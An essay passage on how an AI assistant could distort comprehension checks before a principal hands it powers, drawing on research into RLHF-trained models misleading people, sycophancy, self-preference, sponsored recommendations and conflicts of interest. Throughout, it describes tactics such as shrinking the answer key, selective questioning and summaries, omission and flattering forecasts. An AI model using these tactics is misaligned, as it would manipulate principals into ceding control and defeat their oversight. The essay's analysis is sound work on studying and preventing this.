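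Repeated checks also need a way for people to fail. The jail study turned away four people who could not answer every question after three attempts, although they were ready to sign. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* set the same limit. Both teams were willing to lose volunteers who failed, which makes their passes more believable. If Maria's assistant never records a fail, its passes are very weak evidence that the principals understood.

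### Shortening the answer key

The questions in the biobank survey came from a panel of experts who had agreed on what a person must understand before consent is valid, with at least 70 per cent endorsing each point. After the survey, Beskow and Weinfurt showed the panel how many members of the public had failed each question and asked what should happen to those people.

For several of the supposedly essential points, more than 30 per cent of the experts now said that people who got them wrong should still be allowed to enrol. "We all kinda backed down," one said afterwards. In follow-up interviews with about half the panel, more than three-quarters of those interviewed still liked the idea of a minimum level of understanding, but about half would have enrolled people who fell below it. One expert worried that a strict standard would leave too few people in the studies.

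They had respectable reasons. Giving a sample to a biobank carries little risk, ethics boards already review the research, and some people may reasonably not care about the details. The experts may also have required too much understanding at first, in which case the survey helped them notice. Most thought people should have to understand more before joining a risky cancer drug trial, although few changed their minds about whether to turn away people who didn't understand enough.

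The order of events should worry Maria. The experts decided what mattered, found out that many people would fail, and then decided that less of it mattered. An assistant that wrote its own answer key could do this after every batch of conversations. Suppose six principals in ten fail to mention that their staff would lose touch with the suppliers. The assistant could explain this better, or it could raise its pass rate by dropping the point from the key. Other principals could then pass the check without ever thinking about the loss of contact, which was Maria's reason for refusing.

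A point that is irrelevant to the decision should be removed from the key, even if everyone gets it right. But if many principals get a point wrong, that is a reason to check the explanation first, and whoever removes a point should be able to say why principals can decide well without it.

### Asking the explainer

A manager who distrusts the pass rate could ask the explainer whether the person really understood. But explainers can be too optimistic for their answers to help much, as the anaesthetists in Leipzig were when they thought nearly everyone had understood. Such judgements also have other problems.

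In *Patients' and physicians' disagreement on patients' understanding of clinical cancer trial information*, Dellson, Carlsson and colleagues (2019) studied 46 patients and 17 physicians in Sweden, just after the patients had heard about a cancer trial they could join. The patients rated their own understanding of seven points, such as the treatment's side effects, and the physicians rated the patients' understanding of the same points. The patients also took a 12-question multiple-choice test on clinical trials.

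These physicians were more cautious than their patients in judging what the patients had understood. Depending on the point, 42 to 72 per cent of physicians fully agreed that the patient had understood, compared with 65 to 91 per cent of patients. Neither set of ratings was related to the test scores, so the physicians' caution did not help them tell which patients knew more.

The study was a small pilot, and most patients did well, with a median score of 11 out of 12, so there was little variation to detect. The test also asked about clinical trials in general, while most of the ratings concerned the particular trial. An earlier study by Joffe and colleagues, which Dellson and colleagues cite, did find a weak correlation between physicians' ratings and patients' knowledge. So a physician's impression may be useful, but it probably can't replace the patient's answers. The trustees would learn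 more from what Maria said about the plumber's two bills than from the assistant's opinion of how well she understood.

### How regulators test investors

In the UK, a firm that promotes certain risky investments, such as cryptoassets, peer-to-peer loans and shares that are hard to sell, directly to ordinary customers has to check whether those customers know enough to understand the risks. It cannot process the order if they don't, so it has a strong incentive to help them pass.

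The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, has rules against most of the shortcuts Maria's assistant might take. The rules are in its *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*, last updated in October 2025. While customers are answering, the firm must not give them any help or feedback that might affect the substance of their answers. It should avoid yes-or-no questions, and multiple-choice questions should offer at least three plausible answers, not counting "do not know".

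If a customer fails, the firm must not reveal which answers were responsible, and it must ask different questions next time. These should differ enough that the customer can't work out the answers from the previous result. After the second and any later failure, the customer has to wait at least 24 hours before trying again. The firm may mention that another attempt is possible but should not encourage it.

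The FCA's *COBS 10 Appropriateness (for non-advised services)*, updated in April 2026, also suggests topics that the questions should cover for each kind of investment. For cryptoassets, these include the possibility of losing all the money and of being unable to sell. Firms can still word the questions themselves, but a firm that left out total loss would be expected to explain why.

These rules seem to conflict with teach-back, because a customer who never finds out what went wrong may struggle to learn. The FCA deals with this by separating teaching from testing. A firm may teach customers before the test. After a failure, it may tell them the broad reasons or what kind of knowledge they lack, but it can't give them a list of answers to change.

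Maria's assistant could work the same way. It would explain the handover, correct her restatements freely, and then ask a few new questions without helping her answer. If she got the plumber's bills wrong, it would explain the limit again and later ask about a different case, such as a cleaner who sends a £1,200 bill every week. After two failures it would leave the matter until the next day. This would be tiresome for a small decision, but a day's delay matters little when the arrangement might last for years.

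The UK rules do not cap the number of attempts. If a customer who doesn't understand an investment has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 65 per cent. The required waits between those attempts add up to only eight days. The firm still runs its own test, so the rules work only if the firm follows them or the regulator catches it when it doesn't.

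The European Union is more lenient about failure. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains how firms should apply the EU's version of the test in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II appropriateness and execution-only requirements* (2022). MiFID II is the main EU law on investment services. If a firm thinks a product is inappropriate for a customer who hasn't asked for advice, it must warn the customer. National regulators still report that they follow the guidelines, according to ESMA's *Guidelines compliance table* (July 2026).

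When ESMA consulted on the guidelines, its own stakeholder group was sceptical of capping the number of retakes or imposing a cooling-off period (SMSG, 2021). The European Banking Federation objected more strongly. It argued in EBF (2021) that limiting attempts would achieve nothing in practice, because customers have a legal right to go ahead after a warning. It also thought that customers wouldn't accept a rule that stopped them from correcting an answer they had given by mistake.

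The bankers were right that someone who clicks on the wrong box by mistake should not have to wait a day, and the UK rules allow for this by imposing no wait after the first failure. Their other argument depends on what happens when someone fails. If Maria could hand over her powers even after failing the check, the assistant would have little reason to coach her, but the check would also give her little protection. Requiring a pass protects her more, but also gives the assistant more reason to cheat, so a compulsory check needs stricter rules about coaching and retakes.

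### Training on human approval

Unlike a person, who has to think of a way to coach Maria, an AI model can pick up the habit in training without any developer having thought of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce answers that would get good ratings. If people give high ratings to answers that merely look right, the model learns to produce more of them.

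In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used rewards based on human judgements to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

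The models had found their own shortcuts. Some defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Others wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people used to check them, much like a principal who can answer only the questions on the answer key. The models were small and are now well out of date, and the people judging them were short of time. The study is therefore better evidence that such training can go wrong than of how often it does today.

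The problem has since appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened another reward that had been limiting the flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The good scores had made the problem easier to overlook, as a high pass rate does.

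A missing fact is harder to notice than flattery. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways a model can show indifference to the truth, including "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. In a simulated marketplace where AI assistants recommended products to shoppers, training on human feedback made paltering more common. An assistant would be doing much the same thing if it told Maria about the hours she would save but left out what her staff would lose.

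None of these experiments trained a model to run comprehension checks. The developers rewarded answers that people approved of, while a check compares a person's answers with a key, which could make passes harder to fake. If somebody else chose new questions for each principal and the assistant never saw them in advance, its easiest way to get more passes might be to explain the proposal well. But if the assistant wrote the questions, marked the answers and was rewarded for each pass, it could use every shortcut in Maria's table.

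Researchers could test this by training two assistants, one on its own judgments of whether its principals passed the check, and the other on how well its principals answered questions the assistant had never seen. A week later, they could ask both groups of principals what their assistant would do with the plumber's two bills.

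## What the assistant stands to gain from the handover

A judge whose sister is suing someone should not hear the case, even if the judge would rule fairly. The judge has a conflict of interest, which arises when someone has a duty to one party and another interest that could distort how they carry it out. The conflict exists whether or not it affects the ruling. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it does, and the judge may not know either.

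An assistant that runs a comprehension check has a duty to run it fairly, and it has a conflict of interest if something else pushes it towards getting a yes. Maria's assistant could have such a conflict for four reasons: its developer may earn more if she agrees, its training may have rewarded finished tasks and few interruptions, it may have a goal that is easier to reach with her powers, or it may sincerely think the handover would be good for her.

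### How each interest would bend the check

A charity that lets an assistant choose its suppliers and approve its payments will use the assistant every day and find it hard to cancel. The developer might also take a commission from some of the suppliers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses an AI agent that buys from the more expensive of two sellers, with which its company has a deal. The customer still pays less than the maximum they had set, so the agent has been helpful, but it has broken the duty of loyalty that the law expects of anyone acting for someone else. This kind of interest would probably affect the questions about alternatives in a comprehension check. The assistant might explain the handover well but never ask Maria whether a part-time bookkeeper could do the same job.

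Developers also have good reasons to reward an assistant for finishing its tasks without bothering people. But each payment that waits for Maria's approval interrupts her and leaves a task unfinished, so a model trained this way could come to favour arrangements in which nobody has to approve anything. It would also tend to rush the check, since every question interrupts her again. It might accept "you'd deal with the small stuff" as a correct restatement and skip the question about the plumber's two bills.

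Suppose instead that the charity has told the assistant to cut repair costs by a tenth. Staff who prefer a plumber they know make that harder, and the assistant could avoid this problem by choosing the suppliers itself. It would then have a reason to want broad powers and to keep them, so its explanation would be least reliable about the limits on those powers and how to end the arrangement. It could truthfully tell Maria that she can cancel at any time, but not mention that after a year her staff might no longer know whom to call for repairs.

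Finally, the assistant may think Maria would be better off with the handover. That is fine, as good advisers often have opinions. But out of concern for her, it might mark her doubts about its forecast as mistakes and keep explaining after she has refused.

A sincere view is the hardest of these interests to notice. An auditor can look for a commission in the developer's accounts, a reward in the training records or a cost target in the charity's instructions, but a sincere view may leave no such trace. The assistant could honestly say it was only thinking of Maria, and she would probably find its concern reassuring. It might also be right about the handover, so she can't assume its opinion is a bias.

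### Easier instructions

An assistant could have a reason to seek more authority even if nobody had given it an ambitious goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues that this would happen by default in an AI that does nothing but follow instructions. The argument has four steps:

1. The system chooses what to do by forecasting how well it will succeed at its users' instructions.
2. What it says to users affects the instructions they give it.
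3. Some instructions are easier to carry out than others.
4. So the system forecasts more success if it says things that lead users to give it easier instructions.

For example, suppose Maria's assistant expects to succeed 95 per cent of the time if it can approve small payments itself, and 80 per cent of the time if it has to wait for her, because some payments will then be late. It can give her a plain explanation, after which she has a 40 per cent chance of agreeing to the handover, or a glowing one that raises the chance to 70 per cent. Its forecasts are:

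plain: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86

glowing: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905

The assistant therefore prefers the glowing explanation, even though it doesn't value power or money and will do whatever Maria tells it. It prefers that explanation only because it takes into account how its words will affect her instructions.

The argument depends on the assistant's objective covering instructions it hasn't yet received. If the objective covered only the current instruction, the assistant would gain nothing by influencing the next one, but an assistant that runs a charity's payments for months is more useful if it plans ahead. Its designers could also make it treat Maria's chance of agreeing as 40 per cent whatever it says, and then both explanations would score 0.86. But that requires an estimate of what she would have decided without the assistant's influence, and Max Harms had trouble with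 this sort of baseline.

Yudkowsky's argument is theoretical, and today's assistants may not choose their words by making such forecasts. Even without forecasts, if developers rewarded a model for its success over a long series of instructions, training could favour ways of talking that happened to lead to easy instructions.

### Whether an AI can have a stake

An AI can have a conflict of interest even if, as some people argue, it has no interests of its own because it feels nothing and doesn't mind what happens to it. Maria needs to know whether something pushes the assistant's explanations towards a yes, and a habit learned in training can do that as well as greed can.

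Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether eight models favored themselves. In their basic test, a model read a list of good and bad words and wrote either its own name or a rival's after each. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all matched themselves with the good words. When the researchers reached GPT-4o through the interface that programmers use, the preference disappeared, apparently because the model didn't know which model it was. The preference returned when they told it that it was ChatGPT and reversed when they told it that it was a rival.

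The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on hiring a manager, buying security software and using a medical chatbot. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the candidate who praised the model they believed they were, or to the product that used it. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but Lehr and colleagues calculate that the models would favour the option linked to themselves about 66 per cent of the time. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased lowered this to 65 per cent.

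These models are now old, and the researchers stress that the results don't show sentience. But an assistant that proposes a handover is also recommending itself as a product.

A better objection is that an assistant perfectly aligned with Maria's intentions would have no stake apart from hers. It would want her to make up her own mind with accurate information, because that is what she wants. But she also wants the charity to save money, and an assistant that had absorbed this aim more thoroughly than her wish to decide for herself would still favour the handover. Maria can't confirm in advance that the assistant's alignment is perfect, which is one reason to run a check.

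An assistant may also be biased when it says it is trying to be impartial. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that nobody has counted, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend: if the estimate was above a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In another version, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own typical answer, so an unbiased model's estimate would favour the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it about 90 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.6, the least biased of the leading models, the figure was 58 per cent.

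In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million spots to help the good cause. It started at 54 million and lowered this to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning kept describing the estimate as honest. Qwen models were more candid and often wrote that they were aiming for the good side. The bias was about as strong when the only stake was whether the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

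Nobody stood to make money from these estimates, and the models seem to have skewed them for kind reasons. Maria's assistant could do the same with its forecast of the savings. It could adjust its assumptions one by one until the handover looked worthwhile, then present the result as its best estimate.

The giraffe question is artificial, and many of the biases Betley and colleagues found were small. They developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of models. The standard instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's website often reduced the bias greatly, though Claude's reasoning still didn't mention the bias that remained.

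### Chatbots with sponsors

Most of the evidence about money comes from shopping. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company that earned commission from some airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the models could suggest a sponsored flight or one that cost a little over half as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

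In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and the researchers recorded whether the models mentioned the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
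| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Of these four, Claude was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight but also the least likely to disclose a sponsor. A developer that tested for only one of these problems could easily miss the other.

The models Wu and colleagues tested favoured sponsors through emphasis and omission. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a rule that only prohibited lying would have allowed this. Grok described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted about 95 per cent of the time, although the researchers had picked the sponsors at random. Qwen 3 Next left out the price in about a quarter of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight.

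Customers may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that adding a short request to the customer's message removed the preference for sponsors in all of them, except in a test where the sponsored product was harmful. Maria could similarly ask her assistant for a table comparing the handover with the alternatives. But she would have to know which columns to ask for, because a table of costs and hours wouldn't show what her staff would lose.

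An assistant can also steer someone through its choice of question, which is closer to what happens in a comprehension check. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an assistant helping shoppers choose between two pairs of headphones. One pair is more comfortable, the other has a different advantage, and their battery life is the same. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort says comfort. So does a shopper who cares most about the other pair's advantage but values comfort over battery life. Their conversations are identical, and both end up with the more comfortable pair, although it suits only one of them.

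Li tried this on 40 simulated cases, in which one model asked a question and a separate model recommended a product without knowing which product was sponsored. After a neutral question, the second model recommended the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time. This rose to 70 per cent when the first model was instructed to leave out the rival's main strength. An AI judge examined 20 of those conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but the problem showed up in a separate score for how well the question covered the trade-off.

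Maria's assistant could ask whether she cares more about saving time or keeping paper receipts. She would say time, and her answer would appear to support the handover even though nobody had asked about her staff.

In a third version of Li's test, the model was told that the platform would benefit from one product, but also that it should remain helpful. Shoppers made exactly the same choices after its questions as after neutral ones. This is encouraging, though the test was small and the shoppers were simulated. In the flight experiments, even a mild suggestion changed what many models recommended, so the effect of an incentive probably depends a lot on the model and the task.

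### Chatbots and their developers

A model can favour the company that made it without being instructed to. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own developer more favourably than the others. The researchers found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The bias of xAI's models was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always defending their own company and always condemning the rest.

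A person reading one answer probably wouldn't notice a bias of this size, and Finke and Casper needed a large experiment to find it. They don't know whether the developers intended the bias, caused it by accident, or trained models that came to protect the company for reasons of their own.

The bias also depends on the question. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favorable to Google than to other companies.

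These were all experiments, and none involved a handover. They show that models can favour a sponsor or a developer without saying anything false, but not how often an assistant would do so to gain a principal's powers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that there is still little direct evidence of commercial systems in actual use shaping what people want in order to make a profit.

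### What developers' rules say

Developers have rules against much of this behaviour. Anthropic's constitution says the company doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help users. Finke and Casper consider the constitution's wording on influence weaker than OpenAI's and mostly about politics, though it acknowledges the risk of manipulation.

The constitution gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. It lists a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AIs or by a group of people that might include Anthropic employees. Anthropic also admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

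The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". It counted selective emphasis and the omission of relevant facts as steering, which would cover most ways to distort a comprehension check. It also ruled out aims such as evading shutdown or accumulating resources. In March 2026, OpenAI described the Spec's "No other objectives" section as a commitment to train its models for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

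OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that five values now organise the rules, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

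Rules against seizing power may do little to protect Maria, because in a handover she gives the power away. If she agrees after a slanted explanation, she will be on record as having authorised everything the assistant does afterwards. So the rules about steering matter more. But a ban on pursuing "an agenda of its own" is easiest to apply to an assistant that serves a sponsor. An assistant that sincerely wants what is best for Maria could slant its explanation without seeming, even to itself, to have an agenda.

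### Telling the principal about the conflict

The easiest remedy is disclosure, though experiments suggest that it can make things worse. Before the check, the assistant could say, "My developer earns more if you accept this," and Maria could then treat its explanation more skeptically. Governments and professional bodies often require human advisers to make such disclosures.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that people don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the bias, and that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may give more biased advice than they otherwise would. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, describes an experiment on estimating house prices. Advisers inflated their recommendations much more when the people they advised knew about the conflict, and those people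 failed to correct for it.

The researchers give two reasons why advisers do this. Some feel that a fair warning gives them permission to exaggerate, which psychologists call moral licensing. Others exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Suppose a house is worth £200,000, and an adviser who secretly benefits from a high estimate would say £220,000. After disclosing the interest, the adviser expects some scepticism and says £250,000. If the buyer takes off £20,000, they arrive at £230,000, which is further from the true value than the £220,000 they would have accepted without the disclosure.

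In six experiments described in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice, even when they trust it less. Once they know that refusing will cost the adviser a commission, it feels like turning down a request for a favour.

They may also worry about giving offence. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, ran three experiments with medical scenarios and one with real money, and found that disclosure made people fear that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, give the example of a patient whose doctor discloses an interest in a drug trial. A patient who then declines to join may seem to distrust the doctor.

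In *The Burden of Disclosure*, the pressure to comply was weaker under four conditions:

- someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict
- the disclosure was not common knowledge between the adviser and the listener
- the listener could change their mind later
- the listener could decide in private

Maria's charity could arrange most of this. The treasurer could find out how the developer makes its money and tell Maria. She could then decide at home, without the assistant, and have a month to cancel. The treasurer should also explain the conflict of interest in plain terms, since a disclosure in the small print is unlikely to help.

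A disclosure rule may also affect whether conflicts arise. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on the same experiments, Cain adds that advisers who must disclose a conflict have a reason to avoid the circumstances that trigger the rule. A developer might give up its commissions from plumbers so that it has nothing to disclose, which would be a real improvement. It might also replace them with another payment that the rule doesn't cover.

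The advisers in these experiments were people. An AI might not exaggerate after a disclosure, and Maria might feel less obliged to please software than to please a doctor, though perhaps not if she had worked with it happily for a year. The evidence on AI mainly suggests that disclosure has too little effect. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely changed what readers chose. When readers learned which books had sponsors, those who had seen the labels were about as likely as those who hadn't to stop wanting the book they had chosen, which suggests that many had never connected the label with the chatbot's advice.

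An AI can also acknowledge a conflict of interest without correcting for it. When Betley and colleagues asked Claude models about the AI bubble, the models often mentioned in their reasoning a conflict of interest concerning Anthropic. The models' estimates still favoured the company, and they rarely admitted that the conflict had affected them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is least likely to help when the adviser is sincere. Some experiments find that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, most bias is unintentional, and a patient who rightly believes that the doctor is honest may see no reason to discount the advice.

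Surgeons, for example, tend to recommend surgery, often because they believe in it. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, found that when surgeons admitted this to patients, the patients trusted them more and were more likely to choose surgery. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, explains that people can take a disclosure as a sign of expertise.

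If Maria's assistant told her, "I should admit that I really believe in this arrangement," she might take this as a frank expert's recommendation. Sah argues that policies should move from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. Some counsellors already avoid the problem by refusing to use their methods for selling, and the charity could avoid it by having someone with nothing to gain run the check.

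## Nondirective counselling and how well it works

Nondirectiveness is the counselling norm of helping people decide without steering them towards either option. An assistant that followed it when checking comprehension would make sure that Maria understood the handover, then leave the decision to her. Counsellors have been trying to work like this since the 1940s, and researchers have studied transcripts of what they say. Even counsellors who believed in the norm often steered their clients, sometimes without knowing it.

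### Carl Rogers's rule

The norm comes from the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who objected to counselling in which an expert diagnoses clients and tells them what to do. Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, argued that most people can work out their own problems if the counsellor accepts them and tries to see things as they do. He therefore said counsellors should avoid questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance.

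Reassurance is on this list because it can be very persuasive. If Maria worries about losing control of the payments and the assistant tells her she can always cancel, the assistant has removed an objection she was still thinking through.

A comprehension check consists of questions, so it can't follow the list exactly. Wolff and Jung (1995), in *Nondirectiveness and Genetic Counseling*, take a more useful distinction from Rogers's 1942 book. A directive counsellor decides what the problem is and proposes a solution, while a nondirective counsellor lets the client define the problem and choose the goal, then helps them reach it. By this standard, Maria's assistant was directive before it explained anything, because it had already decided that her approving the payments was a problem and that it should take over.

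Rogers knew that a counsellor could fake the method, and warned that it was not "a subtle way of guiding the client". He admitted that some of his early published cases contained traces of such guidance, but thought that he and his colleagues had gradually eliminated it.

### Why genetic counsellors adopted it

Genetic counsellors help people understand inherited diseases and make decisions about them, such as whether to have a test or continue a pregnancy. The geneticist Sheldon Reed, who introduced the term "genetic counseling" in 1947, wanted to separate the work from eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who had children. Leaving the decision to the family clearly distinguished counselling from eugenics.

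Wolff and Jung suggest two other reasons why the norm caught on. Many early genetic counsellors were biologists, who weren't used to telling patients what to do. Social workers and psychologists later joined the field in the United States and brought Rogers's rules with them.

By the late 1980s, most medical geneticists in most of the countries in one international survey said they were committed to nondirectiveness. All of them wanted to help individuals decide, but 97 per cent also wanted to prevent genetic disease, and 54 per cent wanted to reduce the number of people carrying genes for it. These goals conflict when a couple understands the risk and decides to have a child anyway. An assistant has the same problem if its goals are for Maria to decide for herself and to accept the handover.

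Wolff and Jung suspect that the word "nondirective" helped the profession avoid discussing this conflict. The word was also a good defence against critics who accused geneticists of practising eugenics, because a counsellor who doesn't direct anyone can't be pursuing a sinister aim.

### What the transcripts show

In 1966, Charles Truax, a former student of Rogers, published an analysis of Rogers's therapy transcripts. He found that Rogers responded more favourably to some kinds of statement than to others. Miller (2012) writes in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* that Rogers was unaware of this and denied it.

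If a counsellor responds warmly to only some remarks, the client is likely to make more of them. Even a slight response may be enough. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, in a passage quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 19* (2023), mentions experiments in which interviewers shaped what people said with "very slight reinforcements and punishments". Truax studied the therapy of only one client, so the analysis can't show how common this is, but it does show that the inventor of the nondirective norm could break it without noticing.

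Genetic counsellors break the rule of nondirectiveness more openly. In *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, Michie and colleagues (1997) used transcripts of 131 consultations to count the statements that gave advice, evaluated what clients did, thought or felt, or selectively reinforced it. The average consultation contained about 13 of these directive statements, made up of 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluative statements and 1.7 reinforcing ones.

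Neither the counsellors nor their clients rated the consultations as uniformly nondirective, so the counsellors, unlike Rogers, seem to have been partly aware that they were being directive. The count doesn't show how much each statement mattered. One remark about what a sensible parent would do could influence a client more than a dozen tips about appointments.

Michie and colleagues found no clear link between how directive a consultation was and how clients fared afterwards on measures such as satisfaction and anxiety. This is mildly reassuring, but those measures are poor tests of whether a counsellor steered the client. A client who has been talked into a decision may be happy with it, as the e-book experiment suggests.

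### What counsellors mean by the word

A norm is hard to follow when people define it in different ways. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer (2022), in *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, surveyed 35 Polish clinical geneticists, almost a third of those in the country. All but one called nondirectiveness important or very important. Of the 31 who defined it, 21 mentioned giving the patient full and true information, 21 mentioned not influencing the decision, and 17 mentioned enabling the patient to decide independently.

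The researchers then described six things a counsellor might do and asked which were directive. The respondents did not unanimously call any of them directive. Only 23 of the 35 thought it was directive to make a diagnosis sound better or worse than it was. The other 12 could presumably have made Maria's handover sound better than it was and still considered themselves nondirective. 22 of the 35 could think of situations in which a geneticist ought to be directive, for example when a patient's choice might turn out badly.

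The survey was small and took place in 2016, in a country where a geneticist's certificate could determine whether a woman got a legal abortion. But practitioners elsewhere also disagree about what being nondirective means. Some think it means giving neutral information and staying out of the decision. Others are willing to recommend an option as long as the patient remains free to reject it.

Weil, an American genetic counsellor, wanted the profession to stop using the word "nondirective". It had begun as a narrow list of things counsellors shouldn't do, and had grown to cover many kinds of active help with decisions. By then it hardly described what counsellors did, and Weil thought it was holding back both theory and practice. Others in the profession were debating the same question. *The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling* (Weil, Ormond and colleagues, 2006) reports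 on a workshop about it at the 2003 conference of the US National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC).

Weil would have kept two parts of the old norm, giving balanced information and not imposing the counsellor's values, which are also the parts Maria needs most. An assistant's developer would do better to write these down separately than to tell the assistant to be nondirective and rely on it to choose the right definition.

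### Motivational interviewing

Some counsellors steer clients on purpose. Motivational interviewing, which the psychologist William Miller first described in 1983 and developed with Stephen Rollnick, grew out of work with people who had problems with alcohol and drugs. The counsellor has a particular change in mind, such as drinking less, but instead of arguing for it, gets the client to argue for it.

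*Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) explains how this works. The counsellor listens for "change talk", anything the client says in favour of changing. If a drinker mentions in passing that mornings have been difficult lately, the counsellor repeats this back, asks for an example, and later includes it in a summary. When the client defends drinking, the counsellor acknowledges the point without exploring it and brings the conversation back to change. Miller and Rollnick describe people as "literally talking themselves into change".

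The method relies on a well-known finding in social psychology. Miller says that people who argue for a position on something that matters to them are likely to move towards it, provided nobody has obviously pressured them. Someone forced at gunpoint to promise to change doesn't become committed to changing. The counsellor's influence therefore works best when the client doesn't feel influenced, which also makes it hard for the client to object.

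Suppose Maria discusses the handover with her assistant and gives four reasons for it and six against. The assistant asks her to say more about all four reasons for it but only two of those against, then summarises the points she expanded on. The summary has twice as many reasons for the handover as against it, although she began with more against. The assistant has given no advice and said nothing false, and every reason in the summary is Maria's, so a trustee reading the transcript might think it had listened well.

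Miller and Rollnick deny that the method is a trick, saying that it can't create a motive in someone who has none. Pushing too hard can also backfire. In one trial with drug users, the manual required counsellors to end their only session with each client by making a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients went along with this and stayed almost completely off drugs for a year. The others had also been talking themselves into change, but their commitment fell back to zero just as the planning began, and they kept using drugs, though about half as often as before. An assistant that asked Maria too soon when she would like the handover to start might undo her commitment in the same way, so a more skilful one would wait until she was ready.

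### Equipoise and the waitress test

Miller doesn't think counsellors should always steer clients. Miller uses "equipoise" to mean a counsellor's deliberate choice not to favour either outcome of a client's decision. Miller urges counsellors to make this choice consciously, because those who haven't thought about it may steer clients by accident.

Miller thinks a counsellor should stay out of a client's decision about whether to have children. He is less neutral about a teenager deciding whether to use condoms, and not neutral at all about a man who injects a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine or a soldier who plays Russian roulette.

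For cases in between, Miller borrows a test from a colleague, Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who is on her feet ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and considers whether she would accept the counsellor staying neutral. She would probably not want her taxes spent on neutrality about drunk driving, but she might think that a couple's plans for children were none of the counsellor's business.

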